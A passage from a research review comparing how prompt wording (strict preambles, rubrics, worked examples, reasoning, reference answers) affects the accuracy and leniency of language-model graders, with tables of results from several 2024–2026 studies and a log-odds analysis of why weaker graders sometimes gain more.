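| gpt-oss-120b | 25 | 29 | 64.0% | 13.8% |

With the long prompt, leniency fell for nine of the ten models. Total errors rose, but only because of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. The other eight models together made slightly fewer errors (321, down from 352). The percentages are based on small numbers of errors. For gpt-oss-120b, the percentage fell from 64.0% to 13.8% because wrongful passes dropped from 16 to 4 while wrongful fails rose from 9 to 25.

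The choice of model mattered most. Changing only the model shifted leniency by 23.2 points on average and accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 18.1 and 0.4 points for changing only the prompt. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient, perhaps because it was grading another Google model's answers. Models also differ in strictness when they grade essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), these differences accounted for 16.7% of the total variation in scores.

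Lowering reasoning effort from medium to low made little difference to accuracy (96.5% to 96.4%) or leniency (69.2% to 66.9%). The models still reasoned at low effort, so this result doesn't show what happens without reasoning.

Most errors under the base prompt were wrongful passes, and graders of AI agents tend to make the same mistake. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests graders of computer-using agents, two-thirds of all errors were passes given to incomplete tasks. A stricter prompt is more likely to help such graders than those that already fail too much correct work.

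Detail did help with toxicity ratings. The same ten models rated 521 sentences, using the three levels of prompt detail and four numerical scales. With the long prompt instead of the base prompt, the mean absolute error fell from 0.68 to 0.50 points on a seven-point scale, and the average size of the bias fell from 0.21 to 0.12. Agreement with people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.910 to 0.941. Much of the reduction in bias came from the misleading −3 to 3 scale. Without that scale, the bias fell only from 0.14 to 0.11.

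The long prompt described every point on the scale. This could bring the graders' scores closer to the human ratings without changing the order of the sentences, so the graders may not have become better at telling which sentences were more toxic.

### A "strict grader" preamble on two exams

A short instruction to be strict can harm grading far more than a long prompt. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models grade the code that 570 students wrote for a computer-vision exam. Two people had also graded every student, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. The neutral prompt included a reference solution and a detailed rubric, and described the grader as a "strict but fair" teaching assistant.

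The strict version replaced that description with three sentences. The first described the grader as a harsh teaching assistant, the second required the "MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that was incomplete, buggy or off the rubric, and the third was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The models could not run the code, so they had to predict whether it would run correctly.

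The study considers a mean absolute error of 8 marks or more unusable. That is about three times the gap between the two human graders. The study repeated the test on a machine-learning exam with 1,038 students and about 65 marks. The human graders differed by 5.13 marks on that exam, so the equivalent limit is 15.7. The table lists each open model's error in marks.

| Model | Parameters | Vision, neutral | Vision, strict | Machine learning, neutral | Machine learning, strict |
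|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7B | 5.68 | 7.92 | 6.88 | 7.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 7.31 | 26.04 | 13.16 | 29.58 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9B | 4.31 | 25.48 | 13.15 | 16.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12B | 5.20 | 8.77 | 10.36 | 6.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 14B | 3.51 | 24.52 | 8.61 | 11.06 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 16B | 5.98 | 12.09 | 16.41 | 9.22 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 24B | 3.66 | 26.03 | 8.96 | 17.32 |
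| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 4.32 | 11.55 | 8.33 | 7.61 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 30B | 4.50 | 14.91 | 11.12 | 5.58 |
| GLM-4-32B | 32B | 2.85 | 9.66 | 8.03 | 12.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 32B | 7.49 | 20.29 | 4.57 | 13.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 4.52 | 13.52 | 4.70 | 10.17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | 3.14 | 9.82 | 10.64 | 5.42 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80B | 5.17 | 11.70 | 4.47 | 8.63 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106B | 5.66 | 21.02 | 5.60 | 18.49 |
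| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B | 4.09 | 7.32 | 5.40 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 480B | 3.14 | 3.78 | 10.10 | 6.04 |

On the vision exam, the strict preamble moved 14 of the 17 models outside the usable range. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave almost every student zero, and GLM-4-9B gave an average of 0.56 marks.

The relative increase in error was not significantly related to parameter count (a correlation of −0.21), although 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The two largest models stayed in the usable range, but both belong to the Qwen family, so their robustness may come from their training rather than their size. The closed models also became stricter but stayed in the usable range, with GPT-5.5's error rising from 2.43 to 4.43 marks and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

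To find the cause, the researchers tested the sentences separately on three models. The table gives the error in marks on the vision exam.

| Model | Neutral | Harsh role only | Role + minimum score | Role + no partial credit | All three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

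The two sentences about withholding credit caused most of the harm. When the prompt called the grader "fair" but kept both sentences, Mistral's error was still 25.05. Prompts that asked for "rigorous" or "exacting" grading without those sentences each pushed only two of 13 models outside the usable range.

For some models, the preamble only moved the threshold. With Gemini Flash-Lite, Google's cheapest model in the study, the error rose from 3.34 to 5.75 marks, but the rank correlation between its totals and the human totals stayed almost the same, at 0.84 and 0.83. By contrast, a model that gives everyone zero no longer separates good students from weak ones.

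The written explanations sometimes contained information that was missing from the marks. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B awarded partial credit in its explanations for 43% of the zeros it gave on the first question. In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B listed correct work worth 10 marks on a 12-mark question and then gave zero. Removing the rubric's list of part marks increased the error in all five models tested, which suggests that a conflict between that list and the ban on partial credit did not cause the mismatch.

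On the machine-learning exam, the same preamble improved seven of the 17 models. Under the neutral prompt, 15 models gave too many marks on this exam, which the preamble offset. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B's average grade went from 10.4 marks too high to 1.6 too low, and its error halved. No model improved on the vision exam, where few had been too generous.

Changing the prompt in other ways did little to protect graders from the preamble. When models graded each row of the rubric separately with the preamble still in place, only one of four returned to the usable range. Fine-tuning worked much better. After five small open models were trained on about 3,900 human-graded answers from both exams, the strict preamble raised their error by at most 0.32 marks.

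## Whether weaker graders gain more

Testing whether weaker graders gain more requires making the same prompt change in models of different strength. Several comparisons in the earlier sections did this, with mixed results. With Qwen3, seven graded examples helped all three sizes about equally, and a rubric helped the larger two more. In other tests, written reasoning mostly helped the graders that started lowest. Five studies that varied both instructions and model strength also had conflicting results.

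Part of the disagreement comes from confusing gain with *sensitivity*, which is how far a grader's score moves in either direction when the prompt changes. Suppose one grader scores 70% with the baseline prompt, 80% with prompt A and 60% with prompt B, while another scores 85%, 86% and 84%. The first grader is ten times as sensitive, but it gains only from prompt A and loses ten points with prompt B.

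### A strict prompt on coding transcripts

The strongest support for the claim comes from RuVerBench, where a grader decides whether a research report or a coding agent's transcript meets one criterion. Peng and colleagues tested six models with a short instruction, either strict or flexible, added to the default prompt. The strict version told the grader to pass only what met the criterion explicitly and completely, and to fail anything implicit, ambiguous or partial. The flexible version told it to accept different wording if the meaning was the same.

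The table lists the models from strongest to weakest on coding. The default scores are average balanced accuracy on the whole benchmark. The other columns give the change, in points, on a fifth of the benchmark.

| Grader | Coding, default | Flexible | Strict | Reports, default | Flexible | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3 | −2.5 | −9.2 | 92.2 | +1.8 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.3 | −8.1 | −1.0 | 90.2 | −1.3 | −2.5 |
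| GLM-5.1 | 80.8 | −4.1 | −4.6 | 91.5 | +2.4 | −2.9 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78.7 | +1.8 | +2.8 | 91.3 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.1 | −5.6 | +8.5 | 88.9 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.0 | −5.2 | +11.8 | 89.8 | −0.7 | +0.4 |

On coding transcripts, weaker graders benefited more from the strict prompt, in almost exactly the order of their ranking. The prompt lowered accuracy for the three strongest graders and raised it for the three weakest. The changes in accuracy for Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi K2.6 differ by 21 points.

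Peng and colleagues instead say that weaker models are "more sensitive to prompt variations" and that stronger ones changed less. Their figures support this only in part. The two weakest models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen, were the most sensitive, but among the other four, sensitivity fell as the models got weaker. On coding, the gap between each model's best and worst prompt was 9.2 points for Kimi K2.6, 8.1 for DeepSeek, 4.6 for GLM, 2.8 for Seed, 14.1 for gpt-oss and 17.0 for Qwen. Kimi, the strongest of the six, lost 9.2 points under the strict prompt, a bigger change than gpt-oss's gain.

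A grader's sensitivity to its prompt is a poor guide to how much it will gain from extra instructions. The flexible prompt, for example, lowered the coding scores of the two weakest models by more than five points each.

A shift in the graders' threshold for passing could explain most of these results. With the default prompt, gpt-oss and Qwen may have been too lenient, while Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, which scored lower with both instructions, may already have had about the right threshold. The changes in overall score can't confirm this, because they don't separate wrongful passes from wrongful fails.

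There was no clear pattern on research reports. The strict prompt changed scores by between −4.0 and +1.0 points, and the flexible prompt helped only the two strongest graders. Peng and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to the easier task. Another possible explanation is that the default prompt for reports already tells the grader to accept equivalent wording and reject partial coverage, so both additions mostly repeat it. The default prompt for coding doesn't mention partial or ambiguous cases, so the strict addition gave graders more new guidance there.

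The exact sizes of the coding changes are uncertain. When the researchers reran graders with an unchanged prompt, the standard deviation of the scores was between 0.25 and 1.08 points, so randomness in the replies is unlikely to explain gains of 8.5 and 11.8 points. The choice of test items adds more uncertainty, because the test contained only about 30 coding failures and the overall score gives equal weight to four types of criterion. If the failures were spread evenly, the rarest type, planning, had about three, and one changed verdict on those would move the overall score by about four points.

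The test also provides little evidence about small models. Qwen3.5-27B has 27 billion parameters, and Peng and colleagues did not try the variants on the smaller graders at the bottom of their ranking, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The ranking of the six graders also depends on the prompt. Adding the strict prompt's changes to the default scores would put Qwen3.5-27B first, at about 86, and Kimi K2.6 last, at about 75. This calculation is rough because the scores and the changes come from different sets of items, but it suggests that Qwen looked weak partly because the default prompt suited it badly.

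### Rules and worked examples for safety checks

The largest study to suggest the opposite is *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026). It started with 37 models, from SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, plus commercial models of undisclosed size. The graders gave yes/no verdicts on 534 items in eight sets. Six sets covered undesirable output, such as harmful advice, personal information and successful jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). The other two covered factual correctness and similarity of meaning.

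Biskupski and Kleber wrote five prompts:

- *Basic, verdict first*: the task and a short definition of each verdict, with an explanation after the verdict.
- *Basic*: the same text, with the explanation before the verdict.
- *Detailed criteria*: the basic prompt plus a set of rules. For harmful advice, one rule says that good intentions don't excuse an answer that could be misused.
- *Chain-of-thought*: the detailed criteria plus worked examples, each with an explanation and a verdict.
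- *Self-assessment*: the detailed criteria plus an instruction to answer the question first, compare the two answers and check the assessment for mistakes.

The fourth prompt's name, "chain-of-thought", is misleading because the basic and detailed prompts also ask for an explanation before the verdict. The fourth prompt differs from them by adding examples.

Biskupski and Kleber first removed seven models that failed a check of output format, nearly all with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. They tested the remaining 30 with all five prompts on about 30 items per set. They then kept the 12 models that combined high average scores with reasonable speed and few blocked requests, and dropped the verdict-first and self-assessment prompts. Only these 12 models and the three remaining prompts went through the full test.

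In that test, GPT-4o had the highest score, an F1 of 0.96 with rules and examples. Models with at least 32 billion parameters also did best with the more complex prompts. Most smaller open models did better with the basic prompt or the rules alone, and so did GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Qwen2.5 14B was an exception and did best with the examples.

The threshold of 32 billion parameters rests on few models, since only three finalists of known size reach it: Qwen2.5 32B, QwQ 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The paper's conclusion lowers the threshold to 14 billion, but that fits the results less well because it would include Mistral Small 24B, one of the smaller models that did better with simpler prompts. The Gemini models don't rank by price either, because the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash outscored Gemini 1.5 Pro.

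The selection of finalists also limits what the study can show about weak graders. Models of up to 9 billion parameters needed an average F1 of at least 0.85 across all five prompts, and larger models needed more than 0.9. A small model that did badly with the basic prompt but well with the rules would probably have been excluded. Qwen2.5 7B was the only finalist with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The finalists therefore had little room to improve, and with 534 items, differences of about a point between prompts are inconclusive. One person labelled all the items, so part of any gain may come from matching that person's reading of the rules.

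In the study's first round, putting the explanation before the verdict helped slightly on average and helped the smaller models most. This change adds no new instructions for the model to apply. Asking a model to review and correct its own first verdict, which also requires more writing, lowered nearly all scores. Of the six models tested, two smaller ones, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, lost the most, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about 0.01.

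The finalists date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer small models may follow long instructions better, so the study is better evidence that such a threshold can exist than of where it is now.

### Guidelines for trivia answers

Thakur and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. They compared four prompts on a trivia test in which the grader sees reference answers. Two short prompts, of 45 and 58 tokens, only asked whether the answer was correct. A third, of 245 tokens, added guidelines, and a fourth, of 301 tokens, also added examples.

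The three best graders, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, agreed slightly more with people as the prompt got longer, while the other graders agreed less. Thakur and colleagues suggest that the weaker models couldn't follow so many instructions at once.

The best graders' small gain is surprising because they made many mistakes that a clear rule could have corrected. The guidelines for the human annotators said to mark an underspecified answer as incorrect, for example "December" when the correct answer is "December 20". In a separate analysis of errors, GPT-4 Turbo marked only 34% of underspecified answers as incorrect, and Llama 3 70B only 23%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the better graders are hard to steer.

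These models are now old, and the task was easy for people, who agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. The study is still useful because its graders varied widely in ability. Agreement, measured by Scott's pi, ranged from about 0.26 for Gemma 2B to 0.88 for the two large Llama models. The weaker graders had far more room to improve, but longer instructions made them worse.

### Trait names or full rubrics for essays

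For essays, whether weaker graders gain more depends on how one defines a weak grader. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of gpt-oss with a short prompt and a long one. The short prompt gave the scale and either named the traits to score or asked for an overall score. The long prompt added the full rubric, with descriptions of the score levels.

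The student essays came from three collections. ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 essays with one overall score each. ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by English learners, scored on six traits such as cohesion and grammar. DREsS has 8,487 essays, also by English learners, scored on content, organisation and language. The table gives quadratic-weighted kappa with the short prompt and the gain from the full rubric.

| Grader | ASAP, short | Gain | ELLIPSE, short | Gain | DREsS, short | Gain |
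|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 | +0.068 | 0.321 | −0.086 | 0.414 | −0.020 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 | +0.096 | 0.201 | +0.013 | 0.371 | −0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.373 | +0.090 | 0.184 | −0.011 | 0.267 | −0.051 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.137 | +0.124 | 0.078 | 0.000 | 0.123 | −0.023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.117 | +0.182 | 0.070 | +0.030 | 0.091 | −0.017 |

For overall scores, the full rubric helped every grader, and the graders with the lowest baseline scores gained most. This supports the claim that weaker graders gain more if "weaker" means a lower baseline score, but not if it means a smaller model. Llama 3.1 405B gained more than the 8B and 70B versions, and gpt-oss-120b gained more than gpt-oss-20b.

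The weaker graders' advantage also shrinks when gains are measured as a share of the gap between baseline agreement and perfect agreement, which is 1. The rubric closed 14% of that gap for Llama 3.1 8B, 15% for the 70B version, 19% for the 405B version, 14% for gpt-oss-20b and 21% for gpt-oss-120b. These shares have no clear relation to the baseline.

Much of the gain in kappa probably came from correcting harsh scores, since such a correction can raise kappa by itself. With the short prompt, gpt-oss-120b's overall scores were 1.47 points too low on average on a six-point scale. The full rubric reduced this error to 0.68 points. That was the largest correction among the five models, and gpt-oss-120b also had the largest gain in kappa.

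The gpt-oss models are weak graders only on some tasks. On RuVerBench's research reports, gpt-oss-20b did far better than Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama did better on essays.

Some of the rubric's benefit may also come from the model giving more whole-number scores. With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B matched the human overall score exactly on 17.4% of essays, and its mean absolute error was 0.73 points. If it had given only whole numbers, every mismatch would have been off by at least one point, and the error would have been at least 0.83. The model must therefore often have given fractional scores, although the prompt asked for whole numbers. With the full rubric, exact matches rose to 47.1%.

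The full rubric mostly made graders worse at scoring separate traits. On ELLIPSE, Llama 3.1 70B, the best grader, lost 0.086, while the other four hardly changed. On DREsS, all five lost a little, and Llama 3.1 8B lost most. The rubric made Llama 3.1 70B harsher on cohesion. Its scores went from an average of 0.12 points too low to 0.55 too low, and its kappa fell from 0.566 to 0.412. Kucia and colleagues suggest that descriptions of several traits interfere with each other when given together. That would explain why a rubric helps with one score and hurts with six, but not why the best grader lost most on ELLIPSE.

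These differences are estimated fairly precisely because there are many essays. The small number of models is a weakness, since a trend across five graders from two families could easily reflect a quirk of one family.

### Planted errors in research reports

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested whether graders notice a single planted error in the work of AI research agents. They copied an agent's record or final report and made one small change to the copy. In one report, for example, they replaced "selenate" with "selenite", a different selenium compound. The grader scored the original and the copy separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score, so a tie counted as a failure.

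For four of the graders, the study compared a single overall score with the average of several rubric scores. Each grader received either the whole text or only the step or passage in question. The table gives accuracy without a rubric and, in brackets, the gain from the rubric in percentage points. The first two columns of results cover 140 pairs with errors in the agent's reasoning, and the last two cover 200 pairs of reports.

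| Grader | Whole record | Single step | Whole report | Single passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6 (−2.9) | 25.7 (−5.7) | 10.5 (+4.0) | 25.4 (+8.6) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 (0.0) | 34.3 (−12.9) | 14.5 (+25.0) | 37.6 (+7.9) |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 (+14.2) | 56.4 (−0.7) | 32.0 (+6.0) | 34.8 (+20.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 (−0.9) | 55.7 (−0.3) | 12.5 (+20.0) | 23.2 (+33.7) |

When the task was to grade the agents' reasoning, the rubric never helped the two Qwen models, and Qwen3-32B did almost 13 points worse with it on single steps. The rubric helped GPT-5.4 with whole records and otherwise made almost no difference to the two stronger graders. These results go against the claim that weaker graders gain more. Wang and colleagues argue that the rubric makes the task harder because the grader must find evidence across many steps and decide on several scores instead of one.

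On reports, the rubric helped all four graders. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most on single passages, 33.7 points. It is one of the strongest graders in the study by general ability, but it had the lowest score of the four on single passages without the rubric. Its gain can therefore count for or against the claim that weaker graders gain more, depending on whether "weaker" refers to general ability or baseline score. On whole reports, Qwen3-32B gained the most and Qwen3-8B the least.

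In such comparisons, a low baseline score also makes the grader look weak and leaves more room for a large gain. If the score was low by chance or because the prompt was unsuitable, the gain will look larger than the rubric's real effect.

The scoring method may also have helped the rubric. If a grader gives one whole-number score from 1 to 10, a report with one changed word will often tie with the original. An average of several scores can take more values, so it is more likely to break the tie. Qwen3-32B's 0% on whole records shows how much the scoring rule matters, since choosing at random between the two records would give 50%. But the finer scale can't be the whole explanation, because the rubric also averaged several scores on single steps, and no grader gained there.

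Wang and colleagues also had graders write their reasoning before scoring. This increased the rubric's benefit mainly for the stronger graders and mainly on reports. The effect was mixed on the agents' reasoning.

Narrowing what the grader had to read worked better than either. Without a rubric, scoring a single step instead of the whole record raised accuracy by 22 to 34 points, and Qwen3-32B gained slightly more than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. But in this test, the researchers already knew which step contained the error. In ordinary use, a grader would have to score every step, which costs more and gives it more chances to mark a correct step wrong.

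### The results side by side

Task difficulty alone doesn't explain why weaker graders gained more in some studies and stronger graders gained more in others. Coding transcripts and finding planted errors are both hard, but weaker graders gained more on one and stronger graders on the other. The results were also split between two fairly easy tasks, checking a solution against a known answer and checking a trivia answer.

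The table includes the main comparisons from earlier sections. Unless otherwise noted, "weaker" and "stronger" refer to scores with the baseline prompt on the same test. A smaller loss counts as a larger gain.

| Study | Graders | Change of prompt | Task difficulty | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 6 models, 27B and larger | Strict instruction | Hard: long coding transcripts | Weaker |
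| Peng and colleagues | The same 6 | Strict instruction | Moderate: research reports | No clear pattern |
| Biskupski and Kleber | 12 models, 7B to GPT-4o | Rules and worked examples | Easy: best F1 0.96 | Larger models, with exceptions |
| Thakur and colleagues | Gemma 2B to GPT-4 Turbo | Guidelines and examples | Easy: trivia with reference answers | Stronger, slightly |
| Kucia and colleagues | 3 Llama 3.1 and 2 gpt-oss models | Full rubric, one overall score | Hard: kappa 0.12 to 0.53 | Weaker, but the largest model in each family |
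| Kucia and colleagues | The same 5 | Full rubric, several traits | Hard: kappa 0.07 to 0.41 | No clear pattern |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 Qwen3 models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rubric, agents' reasoning | Hard: 0% to 56% | Stronger |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 4 | Rubric, reports | Hard: 11% to 38% | No clear pattern |
| Murugadoss and colleagues | 6 models from 2023 and 2024 | Full rubric | Varied | No clear pattern |
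| Dev and colleagues | 5 models from OpenAI and Anthropic | One call per required item | Hard: specialised biology | Weaker, on 48 questions |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 4B | Rubric or reference answer | Varied: RewardBench | Stronger |
| Jayarao and colleagues | The same 3 | Seven examples or built-in reasoning | Varied: RewardBench | About equal |
| Laddha and colleagues | 13 open models, 0.6B to 14B | Reasoning before the verdict | Fairly easy: correct answer supplied | Weaker |
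| Soumik | 5 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | Step-by-step analysis | Moderate: choosing between two answers | Only Claude Sonnet 4 clearly gained |
| Habibullah and colleagues | 17 open models, 7B to 480B | Harsh preamble | Hard: exam code the grader can't run | No clear relation to size |

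## Why the gain depends on the strength of the grader

A grader that is right 96% of the time can gain at most four percentage points from a better prompt, while one that is right 60% of the time can gain up to forty. Weaker graders could therefore gain more points even if a prompt helped every grader equally. Measuring gains in log-odds allows an estimate of how much of the difference comes from this limit.

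### Room to improve

Let *p* be the probability that a verdict is correct. Its log-odds are

L = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln p − ln(1 − p).

The slope of L is dL/dp = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1 / [p(1 − p)]. Turning this round, a small step in log-odds changes *p* by p(1 − p) times the size of the step. If a prompt adds an amount *d* to the log-odds, then

gain in accuracy ≈ d × p(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.16 at 80% and 0.01 at 99%. With *d* = 0.4, the formula gives gains of 10, 6.4 and 0.4 points. The exact gains are 9.9, 5.6 and 0.3 points, and the approximation gets worse for larger steps.

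A prompt may not add the same amount for every grader, but assuming that it does provides a useful benchmark. If limited room for improvement were the only reason for unequal gains, the gains would be equal in log-odds.

The formula also treats all items as equally hard. When *p* varies between items, the average of p(1 − p) is lower than the value calculated from overall accuracy by the variance of *p*. Suppose a grader is nearly certain to be right on 60 of 100 items and nearly certain to be wrong on the other 40. A small push would hardly change its score, but it would help a grader with a 60% chance of being right on every item much more.

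### Built-in reasoning in Qwen3

Jayarao and colleagues switched on built-in reasoning in three sizes of the same model, so their RewardBench results allow a test. The table shows the gains on both scales, calculated from their reported accuracies.

| Category | Points: 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Log-odds: 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19.1 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Hard chat | 2.1 | 13.5 | 18.7 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
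| Reasoning | 18.8 | 21.1 | 19.0 | 0.80 | 1.24 | 1.99 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

On ordinary chat, stronger graders gain less from reasoning mostly because they have less room to improve. If reasoning had added 1.01 to every model's log-odds of judging correctly, the 1.7B model would have gained 8.2 percentage points and the 4B model 3.1. They actually gained 6.6 and 1.0. These shortfalls may be partly due to chance, since the category has only 358 pairs and the 4B model's gain amounts to three or four of them.

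On hard chat, limited room for improvement does not explain why the gains differed. All three models started between 44% and 61%, where p(1 − p) is almost constant, so equal shifts in log-odds would have produced almost equal gains. The two smaller models started only two points apart, but one gained 2.1 points and the other 13.5.

In the reasoning category, how the models' gains compare depends heavily on the unit of measurement. All three models gained about the same number of points, but the 4B model made 83% fewer errors and the 0.6B model 39% fewer, so the larger model gained far more in log-odds.

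The large gains came on tasks that were within a model's reach but not yet mastered. This was true of the smallest model on ordinary chat, the largest on hard chat and all three on reasoning. It is hard to know in advance which tasks are within reach, because the baseline score doesn't show this. The 0.6B model started near 50% on both reasoning and hard chat, but gained 18.8 points on reasoning and 2.1 on hard chat.

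Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a grader needs a minimum capacity, because the 0.6B model did not exceed 50% on hard chat and safety. It stayed within that limit at baseline and with reasoning, but scored 58% on safety when given seven graded examples. Whether a model falls below the minimum therefore depends partly on the prompt.

Limited room for improvement also can't explain losses in accuracy. A positive shift in log-odds always raises accuracy, even if only slightly, but in the mathematics test of Laddha and colleagues, all eight graders that started above 90% got worse when they reasoned first.

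### Five further explanations

The other explanations make different predictions about who should gain.

| Explanation | Who should gain most | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong graders already apply the criteria, or reason unasked | Weak graders | Some, with mixed results |
| The prompt supplies missing knowledge | Any grader, on questions it can't answer itself | Yes, from tests with reference answers |
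| The prompt corrects a poor threshold | Graders that are too lenient, if the prompt is strict, and the reverse | Yes for the shift, but not for its role in unequal gains |
| The prompt reduces noise | Graders that are usually right but inconsistent | Yes for repeated votes, but not for rubrics |
| Long instructions overload weak graders | Strong graders | Yes for the effect of load, but not for a greater effect on weak graders |

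Several of these can operate at once, and the same result often fits more than one.

### What strong graders already do

If a grader already applies the right criteria, stating them in the prompt should add nothing. This fits the averages Murugadoss and colleagues report, in which descriptions of the scores did almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo but helped Llama 3 8B and Mistral.

Their results for single criteria fit this explanation less well. For groundedness, adding a definition and score descriptions to the criterion's name lowered GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human scores from 0.365 to 0.318 and Llama 3 8B's by almost the same amount, from 0.226 to 0.180. For insightfulness, the average correlation across models fell from 0.444 to 0.339. A redundant rubric should not change the scores, so redundancy can't explain these losses. Perhaps the written definition replaced a standard the models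 were already using, one that had matched the human raters better.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed parts of the rubric. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic, graded AI-written answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national examinations, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Lin measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the graders. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when the graders had only the official answer, without criteria or score levels.

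So these graders didn't need the criteria. But Lin didn't test weak graders, and the official answer may have made the criteria redundant for them too. In the main experiment, which used 24 questions and the full rubric, replacing the cheaper graders with Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed the scores.

The evidence on reasoning is weaker. Soumik's step-by-step prompt barely helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, as expected under this explanation, but on MT-Bench it helped only slightly more with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which have no built-in reasoning.

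Even a strong grader can't apply a standard it hasn't been given. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), graders came closest to the human raters where a score description referred to something visible in the text. Where the meaning of a score depended on outside knowledge, such as how learners' essays usually read, even the best language model fell short, and all the graders erred in the same direction. A prompt that explained the raters' conventions might therefore help strong graders too. The study can't rule out other causes, including habits that the models share from training and a tendency to avoid top scores.

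### Missing knowledge

A prompt can also give the grader a fact it lacks, such as the correct answer. The gain should then be largest on questions the grader can't answer itself. Weaker graders would gain more overall, but only because there are more questions they can't answer.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this using 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts labelled each answer. Five of the models then graded the answers, with and without a correct answer written by a person. The graders had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate the questions each grader got right from those it got wrong.

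The table gives Cohen's kappa against the human labels, first without the reference answer and then with it.

| Grader | One answer, grader had been right | One answer, grader had been wrong | Two answers, grader had been right | Two answers, grader had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.21 → 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.86 | 0.28 → 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 → 0.74 | 0.21 → 0.72 | 0.48 → 0.91 | 0.27 → 0.80 |
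| Phi-4 | 0.48 → 0.67 | 0.07 → 0.57 | 0.60 → 0.83 | 0.22 → 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 → 0.43 | 0.26 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.65 | 0.10 → 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.13 → 0.55 | 0.12 → 0.53 | 0.16 → 0.52 |

When grading one answer at a time, all five graders gained more on the questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right. On the questions each had got wrong, GPT-4o gained 0.46 and Qwen2.5 7B gained 0.42, so a strong grader benefits just as much as a weak one when it doesn't know the answer. Across all questions, Qwen gained more than GPT-4o, 0.38 against 0.20, as expected, since it had got more of them wrong.

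The results for choosing between two answers are less clear-cut. GPT-4o's kappa rose by 0.35 even on questions it had answered correctly, where missing knowledge was not the problem. Much of that gain did not require human help, since including GPT-4o's own answer in the prompt raised kappa on those questions from 0.51 to 0.78. GPT-4o had apparently not made full use of its knowledge until the prompt included the answer. On the questions it had answered incorrectly, including its own answer lowered kappa from 0.28 to 0.14.

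*Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports the same split. Having the grader answer the question first helped when it knew the answer, especially in spotting wrong answers, and hurt when it didn't know it. Strong graders could therefore benefit more than weak ones from a prompt that asks them to solve the problem first.

Correctness is what matters in a reference answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.69 with a human-written reference and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kappa was 0.50 with an answer to a different question, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a plausible but wrong answer.

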